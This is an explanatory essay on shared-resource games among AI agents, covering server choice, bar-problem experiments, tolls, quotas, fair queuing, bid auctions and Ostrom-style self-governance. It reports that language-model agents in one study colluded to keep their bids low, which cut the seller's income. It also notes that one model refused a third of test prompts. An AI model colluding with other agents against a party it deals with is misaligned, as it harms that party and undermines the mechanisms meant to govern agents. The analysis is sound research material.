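| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents used the number to choose a server. In an earlier test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it two thirds of the time when it was 0.7 or higher. Different numbers therefore divided a group between the servers, whereas a common number led most of its agents to the same one. In 7 of the 24 groups with a common number, most agents chose B and the group completed only two to four jobs. The agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came from how the choices were spread within each group.

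The random number made no difference to Haiku, and Luna's small gain isn't statistically significant. Opus was tested separately, with different numbers. It refused to answer a third of the prompts, and its groups completed 5.71 jobs, down from 6.00 without numbers. Whether a random number helps therefore has to be tested for each model.

Haiku did spread out when it had an explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and all others to A. Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They didn't reach eight because the share of agents with low numbers varied from group to group.

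### Does the ratio of capacity to population decide?

Two studies involving Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, use a version of the bar problem with a single resource. In each round, every agent either requests one unit of the resource or holds back. An agent that requests a unit earns a point if total requests don't exceed the capacity, and an agent that holds back earns a point if they do. Otherwise the agent loses a point.

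*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 experiments with three or four agents. When four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. Agents that each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

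But the instructions told the agents to maximise their own points, and the coin toss isn't an equilibrium. If the other three toss coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting and one time in eight by holding back. In the equilibrium where all agents use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that. There are also equilibria in which three agents request in every round and always overload the resource, because none of the three would win by holding back alone. So the overload rates by themselves don't show that the agents failed to play a best response.

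These results also do not show that larger models are worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the method of adding randomness. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

The agents also shared the units very unevenly. About a quarter of all agents rarely made requests and went without a unit for an average of 73.5 rounds in a row. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with simple learning programs that aren't language models. Up to ten of them competed for a prize that only one could win in full, so the best arrangement was to take turns. The programs took turns less well than programs that acted at random, but they often scored more than 0.9 out of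 1 on a common measure of fairness.

Johnson makes the broader claim that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. The sophisticated populations combined different models, and their agents learned from their results and, in the most elaborate version, formed groups. He used seven agents and models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. When there was capacity for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population caused the least overload. With more capacity, the most sophisticated ones caused the least, and their overload fell to almost zero.

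Much of this pattern seems to come from the design. A language model predicts the next round's demand from recent figures, and a program turns this into a probability f that demand will stay within capacity. An agent with disposition d then makes a request with probability

d·f + (1 − d)(1 − f)

An agent with disposition d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. The seven agents' dispositions start out evenly spread from 0 to 1. If their forecasts agree, their average probability of making a request is one half, whatever the capacity, so about 3.5 agents do so. That is too many for a capacity of two but easily fits a capacity of five.

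Learning changes the agents' dispositions, but Johnson reports that when agents formed groups, demand stayed at around three or four even when capacity was larger. These agents avoided overload partly by leaving capacity idle, which his overload measure doesn't count. He found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, but changing the number of agents doesn't test whether the crossover would appear under a different decision rule.

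Agents in the simplest population make requests at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. That ratio is built into them, whereas the language-model agents never learn the capacity. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical cheap software, but this only makes sense if the software is set to the right ratio.

### What changes when agents are copies

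Mori and Johnson give a formula for how much similar decisions add to the swings in demand. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and any two agents' decisions have correlation ρ, the variance of the load is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 people each go to the bar with a probability of 0.6 and decide independently, attendance typically varies by about 5 around its average of 60. With a correlation of 0.1 between their decisions, it varies by about 16. With a correlation of 1, either all of them go or none do.

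Similarity between agents could help in a commons. In the linear game with ten agents, each took the maximum because it bore only a tenth of the harm from its own units. If an agent expects nine copies of itself to take a unit whenever it does, it gains 1 point and loses 5 for each unit it takes, so it takes nothing. Three copies among the ten would be enough for those three to hold back, just as an operator who owned three of the agents held them back.

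This reasoning is controversial. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copies to choose the same way, and if their choices are fixed, the extra unit still benefits the agent. These congestion experiments don't show whether language models reason like this. Mori and Johnson didn't tell their agents that the other players were language models, and the road prompts referred only to other drivers.

On the two roads, expecting copies to make the same choice doesn't help an agent pick a road, because if all 50 agents choose the same one, everyone needs 100 minutes, whichever road it is. Copies do better if they all choose randomly with the same probabilities. With a probability of one half for each road, they average 60.8 minutes. On the two servers, nine copies that each choose A with a probability of 0.74 have an 82% chance of success each, compared with 67% if they all choose A.

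Language models already behave somewhat randomly, since they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In one test with a shorter status report, GPT-6 Luna's agents happened to choose A 74% of the time and completed 7.33 jobs, close to the best that independent choice allows. With a longer report, they chose A 98% of the time and completed 6.17 jobs. This randomness can't replace a deliberate rule, because changing the prompt's layout can remove it.

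Copies therefore do best when each can take an equal share. If ten copies share a capacity of 50 units, each can take 5. If nine copies share a server that can process only six jobs, they can all send a job or all hold back, but they can't reliably have exactly six send one unless something distinguishes them, such as an assigned role.

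## Changing the rules so that the maximum no longer pays

Assigned roles and different random numbers help agents that would gain by spreading out, but not agents that each gain by taking more. In the linear game, an agent takes another unit whenever its gain b exceeds c/N, its own share of the harm. A remedy therefore has to lower the gain, raise the agent's share of the harm or limit how much the agent can take.

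In the earlier example, b = 1, c = 5, and ten agents can take up to 10 units each. Each unit gives its user a net gain of 0.5 points and lowers the other nine agents' combined score by 4.5.

### Charging for each unit

A charge of t per unit lowers the agent's net gain per unit to b − c/N − t, or 0.5 − t in the example, so any charge above 0.5 ends the overuse. A charge of 4.5 equals the harm each unit does to the other nine agents, so the agent then bears the full 5 points of harm.

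The higher charge is better when some agents gain more than others. Like the 5-cent price on searches, it stops only use that is worth less than the harm that use causes. If one agent's units are worth 2 points each and another's 6, both keep using the resource at a charge of 0.6, but only the second does at 4.5. To set the higher charge, the operator of the resource needs to know c and N, but not what a unit is worth to any agent.

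N must be the number of independent decision-makers. A company that owns three of the ten agents already bears 1.5 points of the harm from each unit, so its charge should be 3.5. With a charge of 4.5, the company would give up units worth 5.5 points that do only 5 points of harm. The penalty that Kishor and Niyogi proposed for fast servers has the same weakness.

If the charge is too low, agents pay it and keep taking the maximum. If it's too high, they drop work that is worth more than the harm it does, and capacity may stand idle. When all agents gain the same amount, they all take the maximum at a charge of 0.49 and nothing at 0.51, so small increases may appear to have no effect until one makes every agent stop.

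A charge also fails if the agent ignores it. This can happen when the owner receives the bill at the end of the month and the agent's only instruction is to finish quickly.

### A toll on the crowded server

In the example with servers A and B, the delay on A in minutes equals the number of agents there, and the delay on B is always 4 minutes. Two agents on each server give the lowest total delay, 12 minutes, but a third agent gains by moving to A. A toll equal to the delay each user adds for the others would prevent that move.

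1. With k agents on A, each of them adds one minute to the wait of the other k − 1. The toll is therefore worth k − 1 minutes.
2. Delay and toll together cost an agent on A the equivalent of k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1 minutes.
3. At the 2–2 split, an agent on A bears a cost of 3 and an agent on B a cost of 4. An agent that moved from B to A would bear 5, and one that moved from A to B would bear 4 instead of 3. Neither gains by moving.
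4. No other split is stable. With three agents on A, each bears 5 and would bear only 4 on B. With one agent on A, an agent on B could lower its cost from 4 to 3 by joining it.

The toll works because an agent's delay plus its toll equals the amount its arrival adds to the total delay. With zero to four agents on A, the potential becomes 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16, the same as the total delay. The group doesn't lose the money, since the operator can return it to all four agents in equal shares.

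The operator has to know how A's delay rises with use, how many agents use A, and what a minute is worth to the agents that wait, but nothing about B. A fixed toll worth between 1 and 2 minutes would also produce the 2–2 split, but the operator would have to know B's delay and the total number of agents to find that range.

### Agents that minimise everyone's delay

Instead of charging agents, their owners could tell them to care about the group. In the linear game, a little goodwill is enough. If an agent gives weight α to the group's total payoff and 1 − α to its own, one more unit changes what it tries to maximise by

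(1 − α)(b − c/N) + α(b − c)

In the example this is 0.5 − 4.5α, so an agent stops taking units once α exceeds 1/9. But if only some agents are this considerate, the selfish ones keep taking the maximum.

In a congestion game, agents that consider only the total delay make the same choices as selfish agents that pay the toll, so with servers A and B they settle at the 2–2 split. But when each agent needs several servers, taking others' delay into account can make the worst outcome worse.

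In the earlier game with three agents and six servers, each agent chose between a short set of two servers and a long set of three. If the three G servers were twice as fast, their delay would be half the number of users. If all three agents then used their short sets, each would wait 1.5 minutes, for a total of 4.5. If all used their long sets, each would wait 4.5 minutes, for a total of 13.5.

If all three agents start with the long sets, one that switches alone cuts its own wait from 4.5 minutes to 4 but adds half a minute in total to the waits of the other two. A selfish agent therefore switches, the others then gain by switching too, and the group reaches the best outcome. An agent that minimises the total wait stays, because switching alone leaves the total unchanged, so the group can remain stuck at three times the lowest possible delay. If two agents switched together, the total would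 fall to 10.5 minutes.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give the general bound for delays that rise in a straight line, which they credit to Caragiannis and colleagues:

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

The worst-case ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that care only about the total. Chen and colleagues explain that one agent's switch can affect many others, so an agent that cares about them rejects more switches. More outcomes are then stable, including some bad ones. When all agents minimise the total, the best outcome is also stable, so the best equilibrium improves even though the worst case is worse.

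Shared rent can produce even larger losses. Suppose ten agents split a server's rent of 20 points, although another server could do all their work for 1 point. A selfish agent would move, because it would pay 1 point instead of 2. An agent that gives equal weight to its own cost and the total has no reason to move alone. It would save 1 point but raise the total rent by 1 point, because the other nine would still be renting the first server.

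Goodwill does help when each agent chooses one server from the same list and delays rise linearly. The bound is then 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. If half the agents care only about the total and half only about themselves, the ratio is at most 1.2.

*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that agents lose efficiency partly because they decide one at a time, not only because they are selfish. In its model, groups of up to k agents choose together to minimise the total delay, and the efficiency guarantee improves as k grows. This may suit agents that can exchange messages, but someone still has to decide which agents consult each other.

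### Tolls for the worst case

The toll leads selfish agents to make the same choices as goodwill would, so it can also raise the worst-case ratio to 3. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated how much better other tolls can do.

| Toll | What the operator must know | Worst ratio, straight-line delays | Worst ratio, delays up to the square of the load |
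|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| The delay added for others | each server's delay curve and load | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| Best fixed toll | each server's delay curve | 2.15 | 5.33 |
| Best toll that varies with load | each server's delay curve and load | 2.012 | 5.101 |
| Tolls based on the whole network | all delay curves and all agents' options | 2 | 5 |

Knowing the whole network therefore adds very little. A fixed toll does nearly as well as a varying one when delays rise linearly, but much worse when they rise steeply.

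A toll equal to the added delay always produces the best outcome when there are very many tiny users, and Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that on a fixed network it becomes optimal as the number of agents grows. The worst-case figures above therefore don't mean that such a toll will usually do harm.

A toll designed to improve the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023) prove that under the toll that lowers the worst ratio to 2.012, in some games even the best equilibrium has about 2.012 times the lowest possible total delay. With the toll equal to the added delay, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but the agents may settle in another one with three times the total delay.

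An operator that can start the agents at a good split has reason to prefer the toll equal to the added delay, because the agents will then stay there. An operator that can't influence where they start may prefer the stronger guarantee. Chandan and colleagues also show that for straight-line delays, some tolls improve both guarantees compared with no toll.

### A separate queue for each sender

An operator can also make agents bear the harm they cause without charging them. Nagle (1985) proposed this for computer networks in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (RFC 970). These networks carry data in packets, which switches pass from one link to the next. If a switch forwards packets in order of arrival, the computer that sends the most gets the most capacity, so each computer gains by sending more. Nagle compared the result to the tragedy of the commons.

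Overload could waste the network's entire capacity. Each packet had a limited lifetime, 15 seconds by default, and switches discarded it when that time ran out. In an overloaded switch with unlimited memory, the queue would grow until packets waited almost that long. The packets that got through would have so little time left that the next switch would discard them. In Nagle's experiment, 916 packets piled up, but the connection timed out before waits grew that long.

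Nagle doubted that appeals or orders would solve the problem, because voluntary agreements tend to break down as the number of users grows, and orders tend to fail when good behaviour is hard to define. He also saw that automation would not prevent the problem, since a manufacturer can program a computer to do well at the network's expense. He compared this to telephone equipment, banned in Brazil, that rapidly redialled failed calls on overloaded lines.

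His solution gave each source its own queue and had the switch take one packet from each in turn, skipping empty queues. Suppose a switch can forward 10 packets a second. Nine computers send 1 packet a second each, and a tenth sends 11.

| Arrangement | Packets forwarded for the heavy sender | Packets forwarded for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One queue for all | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| One queue per source | 1 | 1 |
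| One queue per source, with the heavy sender using ten addresses | 5.3 | 0.53 |

With separate queues, the heavy sender's other 10 packets wait behind its own earlier ones. It gains no capacity by sending them and bears all the delay they cause, so its share of that harm rises from c/N to c. According to Nagle, the best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting at each switch.

The operator only has to know who sent each packet, not what the packet is worth or how much harm it does. But as the last row shows, a sender that uses ten addresses gets back nearly everything it lost. Nagle mentioned this as a form of attack and left it to network security. The sign of this attack is a growing number of sources that each send little, while the capacity for established users shrinks.

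Nagle also warned that fair switches don't make a whole network fair. His method works best at a single bottleneck, such as the entrance to a network. An agent that depends on a search service, a database and a language model can still suffer from other users' traffic at any of the three that lacks separate queues. GitHub's separate servers for signed-out visitors are a coarse version of separate queues.

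### Quotas and multiple accounts

A quota lowers the maximum m and leaves b and c/N unchanged. In the earlier example where harm starts above a capacity of 50, a quota of 5 units each limits the ten agents' total use to capacity, so each earns 5 points instead of −15.

Each agent would still gain 0.5 points from every unit above its quota, so it has an incentive to get around the limit. If quotas apply to accounts, an operator can register a second agent and take another 5 units. The load rises to 55, which does 25 points of harm. The operator earns 10 points, bears 2.5 of the harm and ends up with 7.5, while the other nine drop to 2.5 each. If all ten do the same, each is back at −15.

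A fee between 2.5 and 5 points per account per round would make the second account unprofitable but leave the first worthwhile. The owner of the resource could also require proof of identity and set one quota per operator. Limits enforced at the entrance, like those GitHub moved to its gateway, don't identify who is behind an account.

Another option is to divide the 50 units equally among all accounts, however many there are. This prevents overload but gives operators a different reason to register more agents. An operator with ten of nineteen accounts gets about 26 units, while each of the other nine accounts gets about 2.6. The load looks normal, so the problem is visible only in how the units are distributed. Many accounts that all use their full quota and behave alike are a warning sign under either rule.

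Fixed quotas can also waste capacity. If four of the ten agents have no work, 20 units remain unused while the service refuses requests from the other six.

A cap on total use alone can make users race to claim it. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes the north Pacific halibut fishery, where catch limits protected the fish for decades but anyone could fish. Fishers competed to catch a large part of the total before others did, which wasted money, put them in danger and lowered the quality of the fish. The fishery later introduced individual quotas that owners could sell. An owner who uses a unit of quota gives up the price another user would have paid for it, so the quota also works as a charge.

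### Bidding for capacity

In the Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent submits a bid xᵢ, pays that amount and receives

(xᵢ/X)·C

where X is the sum of all bids and C is the capacity. The price of one unit is X/C. The mechanism never hands out more than the capacity, and asking for more always costs something. The operator needs no information except the bids.

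If agents treat the price as fixed, the capacity goes to those that value it most. But a large bidder knows that a higher bid raises the price of everything it buys, so it bids less. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the total value at the Nash equilibrium is still at least 3/4 of the highest possible, as long as each additional unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before.

The bound is exact. Suppose one large agent values the whole capacity at 1 point, and very many tiny agents each value it at half a point. The tiny agents bid until the price of the whole capacity reaches 0.5 points. The large agent then does best by bidding 0.25 points for half of the capacity. The total value is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 points, compared with 1 point if the large agent had everything.

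Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested the mechanism with agents running on Gemini Pro. In a game where two agents each valued the whole capacity at 2 points, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise only their result for the current round converged to the equilibrium in such games.

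Another prompt described a ten-round game and pointed out that if all the agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would get the same shares for less money. It advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. In the three runs shown, the two agents learned to keep their bids low. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9.

Yao and colleagues call this the best outcome for the group, but their total leaves out the seller. Each agent still gets half the capacity, so the outcome produces no more value than before, while the seller's income falls from 1 point to 0.2. This is collusion, and the prompt came close to instructing the agents to do it, so the result doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

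Low bids can also lead to a worse division of the capacity. If one agent values the capacity at 2 and the other at 1, selfish bidding gives the first agent two thirds, for a total value of 1.67. If both make the same low bid, each gets half and the total falls to 1.5. A seller can recognise this problem when income falls but demand doesn't.

When more than two agents could see only the sum of everyone's actions, they failed to cooperate and behaved somewhat erratically. A seller could therefore keep individual bids secret to prevent collusion, but the same secrecy could do harm on a commons. Yao and colleagues also tested a repeated Cournot game, which has the same mathematics as the falling-yield commons. Two agents that could see each other's choices cut their use from 5 units each to 3.75, the best amount for both.

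### Rules that users make themselves

Hardin saw government control and private ownership as the two ways out of the tragedy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, objected that he had described open access rather than a commons that its users manage. Users of a shared pasture can talk to each other, exclude outsiders and agree on limits.

Ostrom and colleagues compared grasslands in Mongolia, Russia and China. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and move between seasonal pastures. Russia and China set up state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land among households. About a tenth of the Mongolian pasture was degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese pasture and about three quarters of the Russian. The countries differ in other ways, but the comparison contradicts the claim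 that only the state or private owners can protect a shared resource.

In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded part of the point, writing that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" was to leave out the word "unmanaged". He still maintained that ruin is inevitable in an unmanaged commons, and he described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves out the user-run systems that Ostrom had studied. Even in an unmanaged commons, ruin isn't inevitable if the dilution condition fails.

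In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. The lecture gives two inconsistent figures for government-run systems, 7 of 12 and 40%, but both are lower. Her group chose its cases from published studies that contained enough detail, so the figures don't show how often self-management succeeds in general.

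She also found that people who don't know each other and can't communicate effectively behave much as the model of selfish players predicts. Agents from unrelated operators that call the same public website are in a similar position.

No single rule explained success across her cases, but the systems that lasted shared some general features. AI agents and their operators could reproduce three of these features, at least in part.

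- **Clear membership.** A company can easily list the agents on its own server. A service open to the public can list accounts, but membership has to apply to operators if extra accounts are not to bring extra rights.
- **Monitoring.** A server can log every request, which is much easier than counting fish. In the systems Ostrom studied, however, the monitors were users or answered to them, whereas a provider usually keeps its logs to itself. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, translates this condition into making the use of computing power and energy open to audit. The paper classifies ways to govern AI resources and doesn't test whether agents would obey the rules.
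- **Graduated sanctions.** Software can slow an agent down after a first violation and suspend it after repeated ones. Starting with a mild penalty limits the damage when the cause was a fault.

In the quota example, an agent that takes 10 units instead of 5 gains 2.5 points, and it loses 5 points for each round it is suspended. If future rounds count as much as the present one, a one-round suspension deters it only if the chance of detection is above 50%. A five-round suspension deters it if the chance is above 10%. Unlike retaliation by overuse, a suspension doesn't hurt the agents that kept to the rules. But it fails if the operator can return under a new name.

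Rapid growth in the number of users can also undermine such rules. Ostrom and colleagues note that newcomers often don't share the existing users' norms or their understanding of the resource. The existing users may then stop restraining themselves and take as much as they can. If new agents arrive faster than the members can admit and monitor them, a managed commons turns back into open access.

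### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Term changed | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per unit | The net gain falls from b to b − t | The harm c and the number of independent decision-makers | The charge is too low and overuse continues, or too high and useful work stops |
| Toll on a crowded server | The agent also pays for the delay it adds for others | The server's delay curve, its load and the value of a minute | Agents that need several servers get stuck in a bad split |
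| Goodwill | The agent counts harm to others as partly its own | The effect of a choice on everyone | Selfish agents take advantage, or no agent can improve the total alone |
| Separate queues | The agent's share of the harm rises from c/N to c | The sender of each job | One sender uses many addresses |
| Quota | The maximum m falls | The capacity and the operator behind each account | Operators register more agents, or capacity stays idle |
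| Bidding | Each unit has a price, and the load can't exceed C | The bids | Agents keep their bids low together |
| Users' own rules | Overuse brings an expected sanction | The members and the amount each one uses | Violations go undetected, or newcomers ignore the rules |
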